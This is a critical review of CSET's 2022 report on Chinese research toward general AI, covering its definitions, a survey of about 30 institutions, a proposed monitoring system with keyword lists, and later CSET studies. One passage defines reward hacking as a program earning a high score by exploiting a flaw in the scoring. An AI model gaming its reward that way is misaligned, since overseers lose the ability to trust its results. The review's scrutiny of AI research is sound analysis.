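# CSET's 2022 report on China's research toward general artificial intelligence

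## The question the report asked and its definition of general AI

*China's Advanced AI Research* (2022) is a report on China's efforts to build broadly capable artificial intelligence. William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang, Daniel Chou and Brian Fleeger wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organization at Georgetown University that studies the security effects of new technology for policymakers. They asked who in China is taking what steps toward "general" AI, and searched publicly available material such as scientific papers, institute websites, news, grant records and job advertisements. They produced a list of some 30 institutions and a pilot for a monitoring system, or "watchboard", which they thought the United States needed and lacked.

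CSET's 2022 report defines general AI as software that works autonomously in new situations and across many kinds of task, whether or not it resembles human intelligence. Narrow AI, by contrast, does only one kind of task, such as recognizing faces. The report does not assess how China's future capabilities would compare with those of other countries.

### Where the question came from

According to CSET's staff profile *William Hannas*, he holds a doctorate in East Asian languages and linguistics, has written books on Asian writing systems, and belonged to the Senior Intelligence Service of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). He also monitored Asian-language publications with the CIA's Open Source Enterprise. The Washington Times (2025) reports that he once oversaw the agency's open-source work on Chinese science and technology.

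The report opens with the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) provides the English text. The council wanted Chinese AI to be in step with advanced world levels by 2020, China to make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and the country to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The plan's first paragraph also includes the aim of building China's "first-mover advantage" in AI.

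In *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, Hannas and Chang (2021) took the plan's phrase "first-mover advantage" to suggest that a country could use its early AI to build better AI, and so pull ahead until nobody could catch up. They marked this as their own interpretation. The 2022 report hedges less, stating that a first-mover advantage in AI "implies" an ever-widening gap because AI is expected to generate better versions of itself. The plan's opening paragraph mentions neither self-improving AI nor a widening gap, and uses the phrase alongside ordinary official language about becoming an innovative nation and a global power in science and technology.

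The other starting point was the authors' earlier study, *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020), which described a national effort, under way since 2016, to "merge" artificial and human intelligence by joining AI to neuroscience. They judged the effort genuine but found no sign that a breakthrough to human-level AI was imminent. They urged the US government to set up a central body of open-source specialists to monitor developments. The 2022 report repeats that recommendation and again covers brain-related research, but adds the mainstream AI research that the earlier study left out.

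### Why "general AI" and not "AGI"

Most people in the field would call the report's subject artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Hannas and colleagues reject the term because they think it ties the goal to human beings.

There is a fair case that the idea of general AI is modeled on human intelligence. Psychologists found long ago that people who do well on one sort of mental test tend to do well on others, and they named the common element a "general intelligence factor". The term "general intelligence" therefore described humans before anyone applied it to machines. The usual tests for AGI also measure machines against humans. In the Turing test a computer must pass for a person in conversation, in the coffee test it must make coffee in a stranger's home, and in the robot college student test it must pass enough courses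 to earn a degree.

CSET's report accepts people as an example of a general problem solver, since they are the example we have. It objects to including emotion, consciousness and morality in the goal, because developers then aim past what they need or lose sight of other designs. The more practical danger for an intelligence analyst is ignoring a country whose researchers are less attached to the human model.

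The report's replacement definition comes from Chinese grammar. In English, "artificial general intelligence" reads as an artificial version of general intelligence, which humans have. The Chinese phrase 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) puts *tongyong*, "general" or "general-purpose", before *rengong zhineng*, "artificial intelligence", so "general" describes the AI. The report says China solved the problem "possibly without thinking about it". It also says that the hundreds of Chinese documents examined support this reading, and that the reversed order, which would copy the English, is far less common.

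This is a good enough reason for choosing an English label, but it is weak evidence of what Chinese researchers are trying to build. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that the same phrase is a recognized translation of "artificial general intelligence", so a Chinese scientist who means human-level AI will use exactly these characters. Some clearly do mean something human-like. Hannas and colleagues quote Zhu Songchun, who leads the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and describes the goal as agents that conform to "human emotions, ethics, and moral concepts". These are the human associations that the Chinese word order was supposed to avoid. State documents are even harder to interpret. Where Hannas and colleagues find "general artificial intelligence" in the 2017 plan, DigiChina's translators wrote "common AI".

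### Three borrowed definitions of intelligence

Having dropped the human yardstick, the authors needed another account of intelligence. They took three from the literature:

- Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who boiled down more than 70 earlier definitions, make intelligence a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments. The authors' comment is that "narrow AI" is then a contradiction in terms.
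- Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, makes it a system's capacity to adapt to its environment with too little knowledge and too few resources. The authors draw from this that intelligence is generative and that it transfers from one problem to another.
- Luke Muehlhauser, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has "efficient cross-domain optimization": getting good results in many fields without waste. The authors take this to mean that a system which depends continuously on big data is not intelligent.

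Hannas and colleagues call the three definitions compatible and say they let one study Chinese AI without bias toward any computational approach. Neither claim quite holds. A program that reaches many goals by brute force, with vast data and computing power, does well under Legg and Hutter's definition and badly under the other two. Their comment on the third definition would also exclude much of the work they survey, since by their own account the largest share of Chinese effort goes into "compute-intensive" work with big data. They were right to ignore the comment in practice and include this work, but doing so means their working definition is really the first one, which is based on reaching more goals in more environments.

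### Five routes

The report then lists five possible ways to build general AI, adapted from a 2007 classification by the AGI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. They sorted projects by how closely they follow the human brain or mind.

The majority approach is to imitate intelligent behavior with algorithms. It relies on machine learning, in which a program improves by adjusting itself to examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In deep learning, the program is a neural network, made of many layers of simple connected units, and training changes the strength of the connections. This approach includes large language models, which learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and use them to produce new text. The report gives GPT-3, a language model from the American company OpenAI, as an example of software growing from narrow to wide uses. People had used it for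 customer service, therapy, disinformation and creative writing.

One approach to general AI is to reverse-engineer the brain, on the theory that copying its structure closely enough will produce intelligence. The fullest version is whole-brain emulation, a working computer copy of an entire brain. A less complete version is brain-inspired AI, a term people use in different ways. In their 2020 study, Hannas and colleagues distinguished a loose sense, in which a program merely achieves something brains also do, from a strict one, in which researchers write mathematical descriptions of real brain processes and run them on a computer. Spiking neural networks, for instance, pass information as timed pulses, as nerve cells do. The approach is attractive because a human brain runs on about 25 watts and needs few examples to learn.

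The strict approach needs a wiring diagram, which is supposed to come from connectomics, the mapping of connections between nerve cells or brain regions. When the 2020 study appeared, scientists had mapped all 302 nerve cells of a roundworm and about 25,000 in a fly's brain, while the human brain has about 86 billion.

One approach to general AI is to force intelligence to emerge. Natural selection produced intelligence without anyone designing it, and a fast enough computer could in theory do the same by running a comparable amount of trial and selection. The idea comes from the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. The report mentions it in one sentence and has no survey section on it, though "evolutionary learning" is among the search terms.

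One route the report lists is to accept non-human forms of intelligence. Any newly made system that can achieve a wide range of goals would qualify, however little it resembles a known mind. This is an odd route to list because it helps analysts decide what to count but gives engineers no guidance on what to build. The report helps somewhat by matching it to Goertzel and Pennachin's group of projects that draw very little on the science of human intelligence.

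A brain-computer interface passes signals between a brain and a computer. Electrodes on the scalp are safe but pick up a slow and ambiguous signal. Electrodes inside the brain pick up a better one but risk infection, bleeding and scarring. Some devices only read from the brain, while others can also write to it. Their main purpose has long been medical, to restore lost movement or sensation. Their use as a route to general AI is more speculative, and would involve healthy people thinking with the help of a computer connected directly to the brain. In addition to the hardware problems, Hannas and colleagues reported in 2020 that scientists could not yet identify precisely which nerve cells to record from.

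This last route fits the report's definition badly. The report defines general AI as software that acts autonomously in new situations, but a person with an implant is not software and could already handle new situations before the surgery. The report includes the route on the grounds that artificially enhanced human intelligence is part of AI's future, which may turn out to be true, but it stretches the term a long way.

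### From five routes to three areas

For the survey, Hannas and colleagues reduced the five routes to three areas of research. "Mainstream" computational AI covers the first route. Brain-inspired AI, which includes connectomics and whole-brain emulation, covers the second. Brain-computer interfaces cover the fifth. Hannas and colleagues also put neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate nerve cells and their connections, in this area, partly because Chinese developers are adapting the chips for use in the interfaces. The other two routes have no area of their own, so a project that followed either would have to appear under one of these three.

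The report defends this division by saying that most Chinese AI scientists support it and that it follows state policy since 2016. The 2017 plan gives brain research a prominent place. Its list of eight basic theories includes brain-inspired computing, and "brain-machine coordination" appears under another heading. But in DigiChina's translation, the same list gives equal prominence to swarm intelligence (many simple agents or people solving a problem together) and quantum computing. The report selected its three areas from a wider program, and it admits that it may have missed something important in a provincial laboratory or "hiding in plain sight".

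The 2022 report briefly mentions embodied AI as a requirement of certain approaches to AGI, but does not give it its own research area. Embodied AI learns by acting through a robot or other agent in a real or simulated environment. A 2025 report by the same authors is devoted entirely to the subject.

### A definition without a threshold

A major strength of the definition is that it leaves open which approach will produce general AI. An analyst who assumed it must come from large language models would have had no reason to look at a brain-mapping institute in Suzhou, and one who assumed it must copy the brain would have skipped the internet companies. That breadth suits a first survey, where missing a laboratory is worse than including one too many.

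The definition provides no way to tell when general AI has been achieved or how close anyone is to it. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that there are no metrics for progress and no clear break between ordinary and "advanced" AI. CSET's follow-up study, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, published in July 2023, repeats the point about the difficulty of distinguishing innovative work from routine work. Since nearly every AI laboratory would like its next system to do more things than its last, nearly every advance can count as a step toward general AI, and it is hard to imagine a finding that would show China was not pursuing it.

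The report's definition of general AI is loose enough to include a chatbot, but its warnings are about a much more powerful machine. It says the outcome of China's research will be "as portentous" as human-level machine intelligence, whether or not the research reaches that level. Much of the concern it raises about a first-mover advantage depends on AI that can improve itself, which broad capability does not guarantee. GPT-3, for example, was broad by the standards of its day but did not design its successor.

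Hannas's reply, given to The Washington Times in 2025, is that AI need not be equivalent to a human to be "really powerful and scary", and that a cockroach does plenty he can't with far fewer nerve cells. This is a good argument against using people as the standard, but it doesn't supply a different one.

The same authors soon moved away from the 2022 definition. The 2023 follow-up said broadly capable AI is "also called" AGI and did not repeat the earlier objection. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, January 2025) defined general AI as AI that replicates or exceeds most human cognitive skills. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, December 2025) used the term "AGI" and described it as AI with "the same cognitive abilities as a human", the standard the 2022 report had rejected. That standard is a clearer target, but a laboratory that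 made the 2022 list by seeking broader capability was not necessarily trying to match a human mind.

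## Thirty institutions on three routes

Most of the 2022 report's evidence comes from a survey of Chinese institutions. Hannas and colleagues wrote 30 one-paragraph entries: ten on mainstream AI, ten on brain-inspired AI, and ten on brain-computer interfaces and neuromorphic chips. They chose institutions by professional status, accomplishments, published research and declarations of intent, using Chinese internet sources that they judged reliable. They do not explain how they weighed these criteria or whether an institution had to meet all four.

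They called the result a "seed list", meant to grow later, and left out foreign companies' laboratories in China, such as Microsoft's. They normally listed an institution that worked in several areas only under the area that fit it best. The exception was the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA), a state laboratory in Beijing, which they thought important enough to list under both mainstream AI and interfaces, so the 30 entries cover 29 institutions.

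### Mainstream AI

Big technology companies with large language models dominate the mainstream list. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values that a neural network adjusts during training. In 2021 the search company Baidu and Pengcheng Lab, a state laboratory in Shenzhen, launched ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which had 260 billion parameters and achieved state-of-the-art scores on 60 language tasks. A national laboratory led by Baidu had announced in 2017 that it would build a research platform for general AI.

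Alibaba, the e-commerce company, announced a much larger model in June 2021, with a trillion parameters, and a ten-trillion-parameter version of its M6 system five months later. Zhou Jingren, who headed its data analytics laboratory, said the goal was to bring M6 to "a level close to human beings" on the way to general AI. The aim is clear, but the parameter count is poor evidence of progress. M6 had nearly 40 times as many parameters as Baidu's model, but the survey gives no test results for it.

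Huawei's plan is the boldest in the survey. According to Hannas and colleagues, the company based a five-year investment plan on achieving general AI by 2030, followed by a superintelligence that could build further AI. Their source is a January 2020 article in the Chinese edition of *Dong-A Ilbo*, a South Korean newspaper, rather than a Huawei document. According to the headline, Huawei would invest $1.5 trillion in five years, far more than a company of its size could spend, so the article contains at least one error. The agreement Huawei signed with CASIA in May 2021 to build a "general artificial intelligence" platform is better evidence of its interest in general AI.

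BIGAI, Zhu Songchun's institute, most clearly belongs on the list. China's science ministry and the Beijing city government back it, it planned to employ a thousand researchers, and it was the first state AI facility with "general AI" in its name. Bohai University, the weakest case, is included because of one professor, Liu Kai, an AGI advocate in its College of Education Science who chairs sessions of an annual Chinese conference on the subject. The summary box lists Bohai the same way as Alibaba.

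### Brain-inspired AI

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2018, combines neuroscience with computing and has built software that simulates networks of nerve cells. It also built Wudao 2.0, a large model comparable to GPT-3, to "enable machines to think like humans and move toward general AI". Wudao is a mainstream model, so CSET could just as well have put the academy on its mainstream list. Listing each institution under only one route makes brain-inspired research look more separate from language models than it was.

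The most expensive project on this list is in Shanghai. A Chinese Academy of Sciences center that coordinates 39 research institutions set up a brain-research park there in 2018, with a budget of $1.5 billion. Hannas and colleagues cite a further $2.85 billion in funding through December 2022. Scientists at the park study cloned monkeys so that differences between individual animals do not affect their results.

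The survey describes the $1.5 billion as money for brain-inspired AI but does not give the share that went to AI. Primate research is useful to biologists and doctors even if it never improves AI.

Some of the institutions also share people. Pu Muming, the neuroscientist who directs the Shanghai center, leads another of the listed institutes, advises a third in Beijing and sits on the board of a fourth in Hefei. This overlap supports the report's description of a connected national effort, but it also means the ten brain-inspired entries are not independent attempts.

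### Interfaces and chips

Tsinghua University's Center for Brain-Inspired Computing Research announced its Tianjic chip in 2019. The chip runs both the ordinary neural networks of computer science and models taken from neuroscience, which normally need different hardware. Its designers stated their ambition in the title of their *Nature* paper, which begins "Towards artificial general intelligence".

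In 2020 Zhejiang University and a nearby provincial laboratory produced the "Darwin Mouse", which Hannas and colleagues call the world's largest neuromorphic computer. Its 792 chips can emulate about 120 million spiking nerve cells and 100 billion connections, roughly as many as a mouse has, using 350 to 500 watts. By the figures given earlier, it uses at least 14 times as much power as a human brain and has about one seven-hundredth as many cells. Having as many cells as a mouse also doesn't give a computer the abilities of a mouse, because the cells must be connected in the right way.

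NeuraMatrix, a company that Tsinghua helped start in 2019, develops brain implants. Hannas and colleagues single it out because it openly aims to increase the mental powers of healthy people by "merging human and artificial intelligence", whereas the stated aim of other Chinese interface projects is usually to help the disabled. This contrast doesn't quite fit with the survey's quotation from Li Yuanqing, who directs an interface center in Guangzhou and says that Chinese research in the field is still aimed mainly at "normal people".

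### How many are pursuing general AI?

In their executive summary, Hannas and colleagues call the three research areas "potentially germane" to general AI. In the boxes that close each list, they drop this caution and present every institution as one of the "major Chinese entities pursuing general AI". One is a center at Shanghai's Ruijin Hospital whose stated goal is to treat depression and similar illnesses by electrically stimulating patients' brains with implanted chips. Another is a chip institute at Fudan University whose wireless device was being worn by mice.

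A sorting of the 29 institutions by the aims that the survey itself documents gives a more modest result.

| Aim documented in the survey | Number | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Building general AI | 10 | Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, Horizon Robotics, BIGAI, CASIA, Bohai University (through one professor), the Beijing Academy of AI, Tsinghua's Tianjic center |
| Enhancing the minds of healthy people | 2 | NeuraMatrix, the Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute |
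| Treating patients | 1 | Ruijin Hospital's interface center |
| Research that might contribute to general AI | 16 | JD.com, Pengcheng Lab, nine brain-research institutes, five interface or chip laboratories |

Some of these are judgment calls. Pengcheng Lab's director expects narrow AI to develop into general AI, but the survey quotes no such goal for the laboratory. Still, eight of the ten mainstream institutions had a stated aim of general AI, compared with only one of the ten brain-inspired ones.

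The others may be worth keeping on a list of places to watch, since institutions don't announce everything they do and people carry ideas between them. Lu Baoliang, who co-directs the Ruijin center, also works at a brain-like computing center at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and has written about the role of emotion-reading interfaces in general AI. That gives analysts a reason to follow Lu's work, but it doesn't make the Ruijin center, a clinic for depression, a developer of general AI.

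The authors later found evidence against their label for the brain-computer interface list. While preparing a 2023 CSET study of Chinese research papers, they identified 4,078 papers by Chinese authors on brain-computer interfaces, but only a few focused specifically on AGI.

### What Chinese researchers published

For the 2023 study, Hannas, Chang and Chou worked with Maximilian Riesenhuber, a neuroscientist at Georgetown, to check public claims against actual research. They listed abilities that AI still lacked or had only in part, such as common sense, memory for past events and learning from a few examples, and sorted them into a dozen topics. They then searched Chinese and English databases for papers from 2018 to 2022, looked up other work by the researchers who wrote the most promising papers, and removed whatever they judged irrelevant.

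CSET ended up with 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors. Every topic had some papers, and another 61 discussed AGI without addressing a specific problem. Authors from Peking University contributed to 153 papers, from CASIA to 152 and from Tsinghua to 139. Foreign institutions played a smaller part. Sixty-six papers had an author with an American affiliation. CSET concluded that China's effort to build general AI was genuine.

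This gives the survey some support. Of the 20 institutions that the authors had described in 2022 as focused on AGI, 17 appeared among the 850 papers. They averaged 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all the Chinese institutions in the study.

The missing three were Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for smart vehicles, and two brain institutes. CSET says the brain institutes are missing because the study excluded papers in which AI played only a supporting role. So although the 2022 report had labeled both institutes as pursuing general AI, neither had a paper that met the study's criteria for relevant AI research.

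The authors also calculated that five Beijing institutions accounted for 70 percent of the papers. They added the five institutions' totals, so a paper with authors from two of them counts twice. Such overlaps are likely. Xu Bo, for example, directs CASIA and is dean of the AI school at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, another of the five. Beijing probably does lead, but by a smaller margin.

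A bigger limitation is that the authors were looking for papers of this kind. They discarded thousands on subjects such as self-driving cars, drones and face recognition, and acknowledge that the remaining 850 do not represent Chinese AI research as a whole. The study therefore cannot show what share of that research is aimed at general AI. It also has no comparison group, and a similar search of American papers would almost certainly have found work on all twelve topics without proving that the United States had a national program to build AGI. The study does show that many Chinese scientists, at far more than 29 institutions, were working on hard, basic problems in AI.

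### Language models and their critics

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, language models took over much of the field. Later studies by Hannas and colleagues argue that China continued to pursue other routes. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (January 2025) collects leading Chinese scientists' doubts about whether such models could lead to general AI by themselves. Zhu Songchun said that making existing models larger would never be enough, and compared China's achievements with them to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon.

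Zhu leads an institute founded on the idea that these models are a dead end, so his criticism is expected. Tang Jie's doubts carry more weight because he has designed several language models and founded Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Tang thought that larger models would keep improving for a long time, but that human-level AI would also have to be "embodied in the world".

The authors then looked for the same doubts in research papers. They found 78 papers, rejected 15 as off topic and highlighted 24 of the rest as work on the weaknesses of language models. However, many of the 24 are about repairing language models rather than replacing them. They cover more efficient ways to adapt a model to new tasks, better prompts, and the tendency of models to make things up. Only three have spiking neural networks in their titles. The papers show that Chinese researchers knew about the problems, as their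 American colleagues did, but are much weaker evidence of a large rival program.

Hannas and colleagues suggest that China's wider range of research may give it an advantage in reaching general AI. This depends on progress in language models stalling. The study's main criticism of these models was that they reasoned badly, which was fair of many models in 2023 and 2024, but newer ones reason far better.

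### The turn to robots

*China's Embodied AI*, the December 2025 study by Hannas and colleagues, covers the field that had no list of its own in 2022. They counted papers on embodied AI by researchers at Chinese institutions from January 2022 to September 2025. The number rose steadily from mid-2023 and peaked in the second quarter of 2025. Tsinghua had the most, with 43, followed by Peking University with 26.

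Official support grew over the same period. A national guide from October 2024 sorts embodied systems into five grades, the last of which is AGI. In February 2025, Beijing's city government published a plan to deploy about 10,000 embodied robots and build an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion).

The authors call embodied AI "a path to AGI" in their subtitle, but concede that they can't tell how much of this research will speed up AGI and how much will only make robots more useful. Beijing's targets for robots and revenue would make sense even if the city government had no interest in AGI.

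The 2022 survey could not have covered a policy that began the following year, but the new study shows how quickly the survey's fixed set of three research areas went out of date.

### The list and the leading developers of 2026

By late 2026 the survey was more than four years old, so it can be compared with the companies that now lead Chinese AI. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, covers results for November 16 to 22 from Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The highest-placed Chinese model overall was from Moonshot, in 22nd place, followed by Alibaba's in 26th. Z.ai's best model was 30th. In the ranking for building web pages, Alibaba came ninth, and Moonshot, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi had models in the top 30.

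The 2022 survey included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, but IT之家 names no model from Baidu or Huawei. The votes reflect which answers people like, so they are only a rough guide to ability.

Usage figures look worse for the survey. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that the most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, came from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, StepFun and Tencent, in that order, in the week of October 5 to 11. Only Tencent was on the 2022 list. Cheap models attract heavy use, so this ranking doesn't measure ability either.

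The report can't be faulted for omitting most of the missing companies, because they barely existed or did not exist at all. DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun date from 2023, the year after the report. MiniMax started in late 2021, when the research for the survey must have been largely finished. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, which is not where anyone surveying AI laboratories would have looked. Xiaomi is older, but it released its first MiMo models only in 2025.

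The omission of Z.ai and ByteDance is harder to excuse. Z.ai was founded in 2019 as a spin-off from Tsinghua, a university the authors were watching closely. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was founded in 2012, and the authors counted it among China's top organizations in general AI research in their January 2025 study. Hannas and colleagues did check SenseTime and three similar firms for a stated link to general AI, according to a note in the 2022 survey. They found none, though they thought SenseTime might be heading that way.

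All of the Chinese companies in these rankings got there with large language models, which belong to the mainstream route. No institution from the brain-inspired or interface lists appears in either ranking. This does not prove that those routes have failed, because chatbot rankings would not reflect a better brain implant. But for general AI as the report defined it, the mainstream route is well ahead.

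Two of the companies that Hannas and colleagues missed, Z.ai and Moonshot, were founded by researchers who appear in their work. The 2022 survey names Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder, as one of the leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI. One of the 24 papers they highlighted in January 2025 is a 2021 study of language models by Tang, a colleague and Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023. An analyst who had followed the researchers as well as the institutions would have had a good chance of noticing both companies early.

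## The proposed monitoring system and its two trial cases

The survey recorded what Chinese laboratories were doing at one point in time. Hannas and colleagues designed a system for continuously monitoring Chinese sources so that US officials would learn of later advances early. They tried out their methods on a university in Xiamen and on the city of Wuhan.

### From a list of names to an alert

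The team began with the people and organizations in the survey. They added Chinese presenters at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at brain-inspired AI institutes, and researchers whose papers turned up in a few keyword searches of Chinese journals. They confirmed the institute scientists' employers from email addresses.

They then had to clean the data by merging the different English names used for one institute and separating scientists who share a name. Otherwise, any counts would be unreliable. They put the cleaned entries into a relational database, which stores people, organizations and the links between them in connected tables. An analyst can use it to see who has written papers together or which researchers cite each other.

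To produce alerts, a program searches at regular intervals for keywords in the database, in CSET's large collection of scholarly papers, on the web and in news feeds. It removes duplicates and passes the results to analysts, who decide what matters and what to add to the database. By July 2022 the team had the database and had begun building the search tools. The system still needed a permanent owner, steady funding and benchmarks from outside experts.

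Hannas and colleagues distinguish between databases, monitoring and watchboards. A database stores facts. Monitoring means looking for anything new, without expecting it to lead anywhere in particular. A watchboard tracks progress toward a defined end, as when analysts look for the known steps toward a nuclear weapon. The steps toward general AI are not known, so they place their own project somewhere between monitoring and a watchboard.

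### The warning signs

The appendix contains 31 general indicators, 20 indicators taken from research topics, and about 150 keywords, most in both English and Chinese. The general indicators include bigger budgets, new buildings, hiring from abroad, and the "disappearance" of significant researchers. The research indicators include brain implants, artificial environments in which AI can learn, and the theft of an "AGI roadmap". A few indicators are peculiar, such as increased breeding of monkeys and other primates.

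Many of these indicators are sensible, but Hannas and colleagues don't say how much each one should count, though a stolen roadmap would presumably matter more than a new seminar. They set no threshold for an alert, and they did not test the indicators on past cases to see how often they would have raised a false alarm. They call the lists a first attempt, and they planned to survey AI experts to help set the weights. Until someone sets them, an analyst who receives an alert has little idea how seriously to take it.

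The proposed monitoring system also counts work on AI safety as a sign of progress toward general AI. This makes some sense, since people who expect a powerful system soon have more reason to study how to control it. But people also study safety because they are cautious, or because the systems they already have misbehave.

The report's use of "reward hacking" is stranger. AI researchers use the term for a program that earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Hannas and colleagues use it for China joining international safety projects so that monitors will "look the other way". A Chinese laboratory would therefore add to the evidence that China is pursuing general AI whether it published safety research or its researchers went quiet.

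### Mistakes in the Chinese keywords

An automatic search depends on its search terms, and several of the Chinese ones are wrong.

| English entry | Chinese in the list | What the Chinese means | Better term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | 建筑搜索 | Search for buildings | 架构搜索 |
| Intelligence explosion | 知识爆炸 | Knowledge explosion | 智能爆炸 |
| Embodiment | 体现 | To reflect or express | 具身 |
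| Relative strength index (RSI) | 相对强度指数 | A stock-market indicator | 递归自我完善 (recursive self-improvement) |

The compilers had better words available. The same list uses 架构 for "cognitive architecture" and 智能 for "intelligence science", and it has a separate, correct entry for recursive self-improvement, which AI researchers abbreviate to RSI. The mistakes look like the work of translation software, which is awkward in a report that maintains nobody can track Chinese technology without Chinese-language sources.

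The error over "embodiment" would probably have done the most harm. 体现 is an everyday verb, so a search for it would return many irrelevant articles while missing 具身, the word Chinese researchers use for embodied AI. The authors used the right word in their later work on the subject.

Some correctly translated terms, such as "parameter" and "common sense", would be little help either, because they must appear in a vast number of papers unrelated to general AI. The list also has no entry for large language models, although these dominate the mainstream part of the survey.

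### Xiamen, the claimed success

Hugo de Garis, an early AGI researcher, ran an artificial-brain project with about 20 people at Xiamen University from 2008 to 2011. Seth Baum dropped it from his 2017 inventory of AGI projects worldwide. Hannas and colleagues searched again in 2021 to see whether the work had continued.

CSET found that Xiamen University had a revived AI institute with an unusually large number of tenured and tenure-track posts. One of the institute's professors had said the key to AGI was solving "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of a neural network to lose old skills as it learns new ones. Five members of de Garis's team still worked at the university. Ben Goertzel, the AGI researcher whose classification the report adapted, was a visiting professor there and had written about 34 publications with people connected to Xiamen.

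The numerical evidence is weaker. Xiamen researchers had written 93 papers with people at Tencent, 46 with Huawei, 24 with Baidu, 16 with CASIA and 11 with Alibaba. Hannas and colleagues say these organizations have or plan AGI programs, but concede that the papers show only that the collaborations exist. A large Chinese university with a computer science department would probably have written papers with Tencent and Huawei anyway. They give no figure for a similar university, so readers can't tell whether 93 is a lot.

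They also charted Xiamen's papers on AGI themes by year. The numbers are small (the chart's scale stops at 16), and again there is no comparison.

The CSET report did not find a "hot" AGI program at Xiamen University. It calls this "likely a distinction without a difference", on the grounds that there was ample evidence the university was moving back toward such research. But a monitoring system is meant to make that distinction, because a policymaker would want to know whether Xiamen had a team building general AI or a few professors interested in it. The evidence fits the second description better.

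Xiamen was also a weak test of the alerts. CSET's researchers searched there because they remembered de Garis, which was good investigative work, but no alert had prompted the search.

### Wuhan, the admitted failure

Hannas and colleagues say frankly that they think they missed the growth of a major AI center in Wuhan, a large inland city, and they list the clues they overlooked.

One trial case was a ranking of Chinese organizations by the number of AI papers they published in Chinese journals. Wuhan University's School of Information Management came second in 2020 with 1,249 papers, behind the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 1,316. This surprised CSET's analysts, who had followed Chinese AI for years. But the school had ranked first in 2015, with 1,037 papers, and its output grew by 20 percent over the next five years, compared with 69 percent for the university that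 overtook it. The ranking therefore identified a school that had long published heavily, not one that had risen suddenly.

The ranking is also hard to interpret. Some entries are whole universities and others are single schools, so an organization's position may depend partly on how the database recorded its name. Wuhan University of Technology, a different institution, did climb quickly, from 42nd to 17th.

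Grant funding was another clue. In 2020 the authors had counted 118 grants from 2018 and 2019 that China's National Natural Science Foundation gave to brain-related AI projects, averaging about $116,000. They left out a $10.2 million grant to Luo Qingming, at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, as an outlier. It was nearly 90 times the average and larger than all 69 grants they counted for 2018 combined. They also left out a $2.8 million grant to Li Pengcheng at the same university.

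A warning system should alert someone to an outlier, even though setting one aside is reasonable when calculating an average. This is the best lesson of the case, and such an alert is easy to program.

It is less clear that the grant pointed to what happened next. Luo's grant was for mapping brains, and the institute he founded was already on the list of 30. An analyst who had noticed the grant would have had no particular reason to expect the computing projects that followed in Wuhan in 2021. In May a large AI computing center opened there, and CASIA and Huawei announced that they would build their general AI platform in the city. In July CASIA announced Zidong Taichu, a model for text, images and sound that ran on Huawei technology and used the new center.

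A much simpler tool, a daily news alert for the phrase 通用人工智能, should have found the May announcement. The phrase is on the keyword list and is part of the platform's Chinese name.

### Did the missed signal matter?

Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) returned to the city in *Wuhan's AI Development* and described it as the test bed for a Chinese route to AGI. Their evidence for the facilities is good. Photographs show two computing centers side by side. According to the provincial government, the AI center opened with 100 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second) and had reached 400 by September 2024. The neighboring supercomputing center opened in 2022 and came first and second in the world on two tests in an international ranking. CASIA and Peking University each lead an AI institute in the same district.

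Four hundred petaflops is useful to local companies but small for training a leading model. About 400 Nvidia H100 chips can provide that much, and the biggest AI companies use tens of thousands. The city as a whole has far more computing power. A local newspaper projected 30,000 petaflops for 2025, though that total covers many centers with different owners and purposes.

The facilities' achievements are harder to establish because the study relies heavily on the developers' own statements. The claim that Zidong Taichu reasons in a way "closer to" human thinking comes from a city newspaper. No CASIA model appears in either of the late-2026 rankings discussed earlier. According to an endnote, the study's figure of 995 "AI enterprises" in Wuhan counts companies that use AI services, so it is weak evidence of the city's research.

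The study covers a "social simulator", which Zhu Songchun's colleagues at the Peking University institute describe as a virtual society of artificial agents, fed with data about people and public services, where officials could try out policies. Zhu presented version 1.0 in October 2024 and said it could help monitor population flows and give early warning of social problems. In March 2025 a colleague at BIGAI said it could model millions of people.

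Hannas and colleagues go further, writing that the institutions are deploying the simulator across daily life and that the AI is meant to learn from the people it helps to govern until it becomes AGI. They have evidence that the developers want something like this, but their only evidence of the simulator's performance comes from announcements. They have no independent test and no example of a decision that officials made with it.

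Two supporting points are also weaker than they look. The study treats a 2025 funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation as confirmation that the state backs the simulator, but the quoted passage is a general call for research on many-agent simulations and does not mention Wuhan. The study also cites a Tsinghua simulation as continued development of the same project, but that simulation's agents run on large language models, and the Wuhan developers present their system as fundamentally different from such models.

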